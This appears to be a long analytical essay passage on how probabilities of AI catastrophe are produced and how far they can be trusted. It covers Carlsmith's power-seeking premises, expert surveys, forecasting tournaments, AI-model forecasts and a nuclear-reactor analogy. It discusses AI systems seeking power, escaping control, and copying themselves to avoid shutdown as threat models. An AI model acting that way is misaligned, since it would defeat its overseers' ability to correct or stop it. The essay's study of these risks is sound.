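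The legal case for precaution as a general principle is weak. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law, and some scholars confine it to the environment. The argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is weaker still. Druzin and colleagues find this logical because developers hold the relevant information, but concede that it lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof.

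Critics of regulation also dispute the comparison of harms. The law professor John McGinnis argues that the benefits of AI are nearly certain while experts disagree about the danger, so he would postpone regulation until officials know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that treaties call for cost-effective measures, meaning those that achieve a given level of protection at the lowest cost, whether or not the benefits exceed the costs. This is a fair reading of the law, but McGinnis can still ask who chose the level of protection. His own proposal is weak because officials may not learn about a loss of control until it has happened.

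Even if a court accepted the whole argument, a duty of due diligence would leave governments a wide choice of measures, from requiring a risk assessment to stopping the training of new models. A state could also claim that it protected its citizens' lives best by helping its own laboratories stay ahead of a careless rival. The duty to cooperate may therefore matter more than the duty to regulate. In 2001 the law of the sea tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and Britain to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant and to devise ways to deal with them. If states cooperated well enough to restrain every leading developer, the decision table would no longer need the rival's column, and both maximin and minimax regret would again favour waiting. If one important state refused, the others would still have to account for a rival in their decisions.

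## How probabilities of AI catastrophe are produced

A laboratory that decides by expected value has to estimate *p*, unlike one that follows maximin or minimax regret. Harford jokes that anyone frustrated by the complications can "just make up a number", and in a short post Hubinger gives a figure of more than 10% within a decade without showing how he reached it. Other researchers have published their working. Some multiply the probabilities of the steps in an argument, others survey experts or run forecasting tournaments, and since September 2026 one institute has published forecasts by AI models. Their estimates differ partly because they ask about different events with different deadlines.

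### Multiplying the steps of an argument

The best-known calculation is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 humanity loses power to AI, permanently and without intending to, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how power would help carry them out. His argument has six premises, and he gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

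| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
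| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, still by 2070, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises.

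The 40% for premise 5 is the chance that humanity loses power if the earlier premises are true and AI has already done as much damage as about six Hurricane Katrinas. Someone who fully imagined that world might give a much higher probability than someone who considered premise 5 by itself. Carlsmith listed the failure to imagine it fully among the possible biases of his method.

The product is also sensitive to small changes. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 10 percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by 10 points gives 1.8%. Nobody can judge premise 3 to within 10 points. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

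The calculation is more useful for finding out where people disagree. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, then decided his figure for premise 4 was too low and moved to about 4%. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he differed from Carlsmith mainly in being more optimistic about possible remedies. The steps also make it easy to update an old estimate. Someone who thinks AI progress since 2021 has made the first two premises true can drop them, and Carlsmith's other four figures then multiply to about 10%.

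Critics have objected to multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. Most people hesitate to give any step a probability above 90%, and ten steps at 90% multiply to only 35%, so an author can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing the argument into enough steps. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it more natural to list the many ways things could go wrong. If safety required five successes, each 80% likely given the others, the chance of at least one failure would be 67%. Carlsmith tried to guard against this bias by rewriting his argument with three premises, and also as a series of ways to avoid disaster. Both versions gave a probability of about 5%, but he doubted they were much of a check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

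An estimate can also seem cautious or bold depending on whether people consider the chance that a catastrophe happens or the chance that it doesn't. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% chance of such a disaster by 2070 implies 95% confidence that none will happen by then, which seemed like a lot of confidence to the reader.

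### Distributions in place of single numbers

Carlsmith multiplied six single numbers, although he was very unsure of each. Bates, a health economist, thought this hid something important and entered a different calculation in the Future Fund's 2022 contest on catastrophe after the invention of AI with human-level general intelligence. Bates estimated the chance that such a system gets out of control and permanently disempowers humanity at any time after its invention.

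The inputs came from 42 readers of online forums about rationality and effective altruism, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Each gave a probability for every step in a modified version of Carlsmith's argument. For each step, a computer then picked one person's probability at random, and it multiplied the chosen probabilities together. It did this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why astronomers have found no other civilisations.

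The products varied widely, because one low draw makes the product low even when the others are high. Four draws of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to 1.3%. About half of the simulated products were below 3%, and about one in twenty were at least 50%. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, but that if it isn't, it may be much higher than most people think.

Bates got the headline figure of 1.6% by averaging these products with the geometric mean of odds. Their ordinary mean was about 9.6%. The geometric mean of odds converts each of the n probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, the ordinary mean is 25.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 9%. The geometric mean of odds has done better in some large tests of how to combine forecasts, partly because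 it gives more weight to very small probabilities.

Several readers objected that the geometric mean was the wrong average for this purpose. Suppose there is an even chance that the true risk is 1% and an even chance that it is 50%. Over many such worlds, catastrophe would happen 25.5% of the time, so a fair bet would use that figure. A decision by expected value should use it too, because expected losses are proportional to the probability. If Bates's products describe possible worlds, as Bates often said, the relevant average is the arithmetic mean, 9.6%. The geometric mean would be more suitable if the products were competing forecasts of one event.

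A separate problem is that the computer mixed different people's answers. People who expect the technical problem to be hard often also expect governments to respond badly, and the mixing breaks that link. Suppose an optimist gives 10% for each of the six steps and a pessimist gives 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million for the optimist and 94% for the pessimist, an average of 47%. If the computer instead chooses between their answers at random for each step, the average product is only 2.6%, because it seldom draws six high answers.

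Bates checked the size of this effect after a reader raised it. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gave an ordinary mean of about 17.3% and a geometric mean of about 2.3%. Most of the fall from 17.3% to 1.6% therefore came from the decisions to mix the answers and to use the geometric mean. Bates was right that a spread of estimates contains more information than any average, but this was a spread of opinions among 42 forum readers, and their disagreements need not match how uncertain the world is.

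### Asking experts

The research group AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and for several years journalists quoted its results more than any others. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. On a question with no deadline, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction.

The answers depended heavily on wording. EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion* reports mean estimates from 9% to 19.4% for questions that seem similar. The highest mean was for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of power. A different group gave a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause the same outcome in any way, which includes loss of control and so cannot be less likely. No individual was necessarily inconsistent, but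 the more specific wording probably led respondents to think harder about that danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, now runs a monthly survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely an AI-related global catastrophe was. The median expert gave it a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

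"Catastrophe" here means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. Extinction would count, and so would an AI-assisted pandemic that killed a billion people without ending civilisation. A takeover in which AI ruled over a healthy human population would not count, although it is a central example of what Carlsmith meant. The panel's 2% and Carlsmith's 5% therefore concern overlapping events, neither of which contains the other.

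The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

| AI-related deaths of more than 10% of people | Slow progress | Overall forecast | Rapid progress |
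|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 it is more than twelvefold. The overall forecast depends on how likely rapid progress is. If one person had given all three figures for 2050 and these were the only two scenarios, they would have to think rapid progress 25% likely. Someone who accepted the 1% and 5% but thought rapid progress 75% likely should say 4%. The panel's medians come from different people and may not be consistent with one another in this way, but the example shows that people can double their forecast of catastrophe without changing how dangerous they think AI would be in either scenario.

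The experts' written reasons differed less than their probability estimates. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

Lowering the threshold for harm changes the estimate far more than changing the scenario does. The institute also asked how likely it is that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, about thirty times the figure for a global catastrophe by the same date. Depending on which threshold it used, a newspaper could accurately report that experts expect an AI disaster or that they consider one very unlikely.

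Another 2026 survey sets its threshold for catastrophe between these two. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which panellists answer, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk, out of 24. The University of Queensland (2026) explains that this assumes no action to reduce the risks, and that "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A wave of fraud could therefore qualify through financial losses alone. When the experts assumed practical safety measures, the number of risks above 10% fell to 5.

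These percentages cannot be added to get the overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they always occurred together, the chance would be 10%. The experts judged the risks separately, so the results do not show which figure is closer to the truth.

Even careful researchers can misreport what a survey asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how other panellists would judge AI progress, but when it introduced the panel, it presented the answers as direct probabilities. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the error, and the institute corrected its report.

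The laboratory in the decision table could not use any of these survey figures as its *p*. They cover every AI system in the world up to a given date, whereas *p* is the chance that the laboratory's one new system cannot be controlled. *p* could be lower than the survey figures because most systems will presumably cause no catastrophe, or higher because a system can be uncontrollable without killing a tenth of humanity.

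### The 2022 tournament

Participants in a forecasting tournament can study the question, argue with one another and revise their answers, whereas surveys usually take a person's first answer. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, had 169 participants and 172 questions. Some participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological dangers or existential risk in general. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions.

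Participants first made forecasts alone. Then they worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments before making their final forecasts.

The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would soon have answers, but they could not pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction. For the long-term questions, they instead rewarded people who accurately predicted what other participants would say. This gave participants a reason to take their opponents' arguments seriously, although it could also reward people for being good at judging group opinion. The organisers also offered bonuses for persuasive explanations.

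The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters thought extinction from AI would become more than four times as likely if developers built human-level AI by 2070.

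People often confuse these figures with the tournament's estimates for all causes combined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives median estimates of extinction from any cause by 2100 as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. *Expert Opinion* wrongly presents these as estimates of extinction from AI, which doubles the experts' actual estimate for AI and nearly triples the superforecasters'.

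Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views, despite the payments for good arguments. One participant blamed the comment threads, which they found too slow for such complex subjects. Another often received replies so late that the original reasoning had been forgotten. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people best placed to change a superforecaster's mind had left by the end.

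Recruitment may also have affected the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who already worried about extinction were probably more willing to spend months discussing it. The superforecasters were not neutral either, because they had earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, where expecting little change is often wise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* later reported that short-term accuracy in the tournament was unrelated to views on long-term risk.

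The answer format may matter even more. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when researchers asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. Someone who means "very unlikely" may write "1%" when asked for a percentage and "1 in a million" when asked for odds. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on superforecasters and experts, who are more used to probabilities. The tournament did not test this, so nobody knows how much asking for percentages affected the 0.38% and 3% estimates.

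### Why the sides did not converge

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who doubted that AI was a serious threat to humanity this century and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists.

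Two groups, one sceptical and one concerned about AI risk, estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if it kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. At the start, the sceptics' median was 0.10% and the concerned group's was 25%. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed, the gap can't be used to measure how divided experts are in general. The project could only test whether the two groups would move closer together.

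The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Even the drop from 25% to 20% was not clearly a response to those arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI after GPT-4's release.

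The participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. A good crux is one whose possible answers would lead to very different forecasts. For example, a concerned participant whose forecast is 25% might see a 20% chance of some reassuring discovery. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if the discovery happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. The average of these two figures, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her current 25%, or she should change her forecast today.

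One of the best shared cruxes was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would make the concerned group less worried. But on average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

That small change means the two sides mostly expected the same things in the near future. They also agreed about some of the distant future. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing a severe outcome, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery, within the next thousand years at 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group. They differed over timing, with the median concerned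 participant expecting AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the median sceptic expecting this by 2450.

The two groups reached their dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI. The concerned group began with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived on their continents. They were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, like Carlsmith's, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Neither attitude is obviously mistaken. Long chains of reasoning often fail, but people who wait for a demonstration of the danger may recognise it too late if the first convincing one is a disaster.

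The gap also mattered less for policy than it seemed. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same response, because both were far too high.

### Forecasts by AI models

Tournaments are slow and expensive, and their results go out of date. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, which collects forecasts every week from AI models instead of people. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. AIRO publishes the median of the four models' probabilities.

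The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports results for 10 September in which the models estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity at 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. A few months earlier, human experts answering a similar question had estimated 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The models' estimate for catastrophes from all causes by 2050 was also higher, at 8.5% compared with the experts' 4.2%.

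The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so a median of 6% and a maximum of 7.5% mean that the other three models all gave at least 4.5%, well above Opus 5. The median would have been the same if Opus 5's forecast had been one in a million.

The main argument for taking these forecasts seriously is the models' record on ordinary questions. The institute reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Specialised systems from forecasting companies usually lead, and general models like Claude and ChatGPT are about six months behind.

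Both AI and human forecasters have done less well at predicting the progress of AI itself. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 the best of them gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year. AI did solve one of these famous open questions in mathematics. If the models underestimate progress in the same way when they forecast catastrophe, their figures for the next few years may be too low, because they also assign a higher risk to faster progress.

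AIRO tries to measure that connection with conditional questions. Each model first predicts the top score on the ability index six months ahead. It then forecasts the probability of catastrophe, assuming the score reaches the upper quarter of its own predictions. In September this assumption multiplied the models' forecasts for 2030 by 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

Slowing development would not necessarily cut the risk by a corresponding amount. High scores might come in a world where companies race and skip safety tests, and the skipped tests could cause much of the extra danger. A conditional forecast describes what tends to occur together, but a government considering a slowdown needs to know what would happen if it changed only the speed of development. The institute also found in about 2025 that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary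 ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models still lagged behind the best superforecasters.

Researchers cannot rerun history to check a causal forecast, so the institute is using Freeciv, a civilisation-building computer game. The institute can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, then compare the results with an AI model's predictions. Success would show that a model can distinguish the two kinds of question. It would be weaker evidence about AI catastrophe, because the game has fixed rules and the model can learn how past games ended.

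AIRO's forecasts are also not fully independent of human opinion, even though AI models produce them. The models learned from human writing and can look up published estimates before they answer, so a forecast close to the experts' estimates might partly repeat those estimates. All four models used at launch came from two companies, and similar training could have given them shared errors, which averaging their forecasts would not remove.

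## How far these probabilities can be trusted

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that a government has to give reasons for forbidding a company to release a model, even though individuals may hold opinions about AI catastrophe without explaining them. They accept forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise and think companies may find them useful. But they object when officials use the forecasts to justify costly restrictions, because they think a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

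### Three ways to support a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement. Using past cases requires a reference class, a set of earlier events from which to estimate the probability of a new one. Car insurers have good reference classes. Their estimate for a driver might change by 20% if they used a different set of accidents, but they can tolerate that error. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows whether developers will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

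Even a large data set may not include events close to the size of the catastrophe being estimated. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses data on over 13,000 terrorist attacks across fifty years, whose death tolls follow a regular statistical curve. Extending the curve to an attack that kills everyone gives a probability of about three in a billion over the next fifty years. But the largest attacks in the data killed a few thousand people, and the curve has to be extended to eight billion. If it bent down very slightly, the probability would be at least a thousand times smaller.

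A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control it.

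Narayanan and Kapoor are right on both counts, so these probabilities have to depend on the forecaster's own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Their written reasons contained few quantitative models. In one scenario, an AI cooled the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wiped out humanity by accident. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not enough reason to trust such a forecaster, because no realistic record could show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers.

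### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Tournaments usually grade forecasts with one of two rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, but G never goes below a floor, ε, of 1%, so G gives a 1% probability to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They ask how many forecasts it would take for the scores to show that F is the better forecaster.

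- F and G give different answers only when the true probability is below ε, which is true of a fraction ε of the events, or one in a hundred.
- On those events, F's average advantage is about ε/4 under the logarithmic score and ε²/3 under the Brier score.
- Averaged over all events, the advantage falls to ε²/4, or 0.000025, under the logarithmic score and ε³/3, or about 0.0000003, under the Brier score.
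- Luck moves the scores by much more. A single score has a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores typically strays from its expected value by √(0.1/N).

The advantage starts to be distinguishable from luck when the two are equal in size, which takes N = 0.1 / (advantage)² forecasts. That is about 160 million forecasts for the logarithmic score and 900 billion for the Brier score, which Narayanan and Kapoor round to a hundred million and a trillion. Because the advantage is squared, the number of forecasts grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, where ε is the floor. Halving the floor to 0.5% would multiply the number by 16 under the logarithmic score and by 64 under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare dangers is "simply empirically undetectable".

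That conclusion is too strong, because in their example F and G predict different sets of events, and most of the luck comes from who happened to get the more predictable ones. Tournaments normally give everyone the same questions. F and G would then score identically on every event above 1%, this luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would give F a 95% chance of coming out ahead under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those forecasts would concern events below 1%, so an organiser who asked only about such events would need about 1,000 forecasts. It is easier still to detect someone who says 1% about things that practically never happen. If 1% were right, at least one event would occur in 300 such forecasts more than 95% of the time.

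An organiser could ask those 300 questions about lotteries, volcanoes and freak accidents, but not about 300 AI catastrophes. A forecaster who answered them well might still be badly wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe that announcement, however good the forecaster's record on elections. Their argument about reference classes is therefore a stronger objection than their arithmetic.

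They also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages inflated estimates, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They say an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range. But she gets the best expected score by reporting the mean. Suppose she thinks that one in a million, 0.1% and 10% are equally plausible. Her middle value is 0.1%, but the mean is about 3.4%. A decision by expected value needs the mean, even though it looks exaggerated, for the same reason that it needed the ordinary average of Bates's simulated results.

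### The first answers from the 2022 tournament

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Some of these questions concerned AI progress, and on four benchmarks AI systems did better than most participants had expected. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to those four results, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported it. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, general knowledge and reading, respectively.

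| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of these questions, the experts gave the true outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. One general improvement in language models was behind all four results, so their combined weight as evidence for the experts' view of AI progress is much closer to that of a single question. Multiplying the four ratios would favour that view by about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent.

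Superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much machinery would be built to capture carbon dioxide from the air, the experts by more. Expecting slow change helped the superforecasters' accuracy on hydrogen but hurt it on AI. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends.

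Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone using the tournament's extinction figures to prefer the superforecasters', arguing that trained forecasters generally beat specialists. The 2025 results give that advice little support, at least for AI. They don't justify switching to the experts' 3% either, because accuracy on the settled questions had no significant correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were neither clearly more nor clearly less worried about extinction. With only 38 questions, the analysis could have missed a weak correlation, but probably not a strong one.

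The surprises are relevant to one part of an extinction estimate, the speed of AI progress. The superforecasters had said that human-level AI by 2070 would more than quadruple the risk, so if they now considered it certain, their estimate would rise from 0.38% to somewhat more than 1.5%, still only about half the experts' figure. The rest of the gap concerns what a very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it, and a score on a mathematics test is little evidence about either.

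Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI's capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. In December 2024 the median of more than 1,000 AI researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect yet on employment or economic output. An extinction forecast depends both on what AI can do, which forecasters underestimated, and on how quickly it changes society, which they got roughly right.

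The longer record of AI forecasts is no more helpful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a study of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier forecasts that had already failed. Nobody has evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology matters more here than superforecasters' knowledge of how to forecast.

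### Who makes the forecasts

Selection bias may also push the published figures up. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that people with this belief can easily imagine AI going badly. People who worry about AI catastrophe are also more likely to take up forecasting it as a hobby. Narayanan and Kapoor think a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community. A few elections would expose a group of forecasters who favoured incumbents, but no comparable test corrects a group that is too worried about extinction.

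Selection can't be the whole explanation. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates who weren't chosen for their interest in AI, and their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, close to the experts' 3%. The question format is a more likely explanation, since it had a large effect on the public's answers. In the version that asked for odds, the researchers first mentioned unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and the median estimate fell from 2% to one in 30 million. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of people who are unsure to guess near a number they have just heard. Published estimates can be anchors too. If a respected researcher says 5%, others may hesitate to give a very different number, and their agreement can then be mistaken for independent confirmation.

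titotal also describes a mistake that feels like modesty. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes is asked whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within fifty years. He thinks that 99% confidence in safety would be arrogant, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Ignorance of a subject is a poor reason to give 5% to every disaster in it, since people can be very unsure how unlikely something is and still be sure that it is unlikely. AI differs from Yellowstone in that no geological record shows which side of 5% the truth is on.

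Other biases pull estimates down. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and some avoid frightening information. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company has a financial reason to believe its next model is safe. Nobody has measured the net effect of these upward and downward biases, so a reader has no sound basis for raising every p(doom) or dividing it by ten.

### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

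Engineers have estimated the chance of unprecedented accidents before, and some of their estimates have since been tested against evidence. In the early 1970s, no commercial reactor in the United States had ever had a serious release of radioactivity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated how often one would. A team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT spent three years and about $4 million on the work. They used event trees, which start with a fault such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They also drew a fault tree for each system, tracing its failure back to pumps, valves and operators' mistakes, for which they had some records. They estimated that one core would melt in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. The team thought its accident probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five either way, and compared the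 chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 people with that of a meteorite doing so.

After complaints from Congress, the regulator asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain only that the study's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The team had dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a fire, disables several safety systems meant to back each other up. On the other hand, it had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they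 were.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average result was probably too pessimistic by a factor of 12, and its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. Reviewers could thus disagree about whether the result was too pessimistic or too optimistic while agreeing that the original range was far too narrow.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) announced that it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. Its staff could still use the probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any decision. Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of a melted core in that time was about 2%, and at five times his rate, about 10%. The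 accident made the study's figure look optimistic, though one accident can't establish the true rate.

The study's ranking of dangers held up better than its estimate of the total risk. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator had not changed its priorities to match. At Three Mile Island, a routine disturbance led to a leak through a stuck valve, and operators who misread their instruments then cut back the emergency cooling. Anyone who had ignored the study because its total was unreliable would have missed a useful warning. Carlsmith's six premises might also show which step deserves research, although nobody has data on AI takeovers comparable to the data Rasmussen's team had on real valves.

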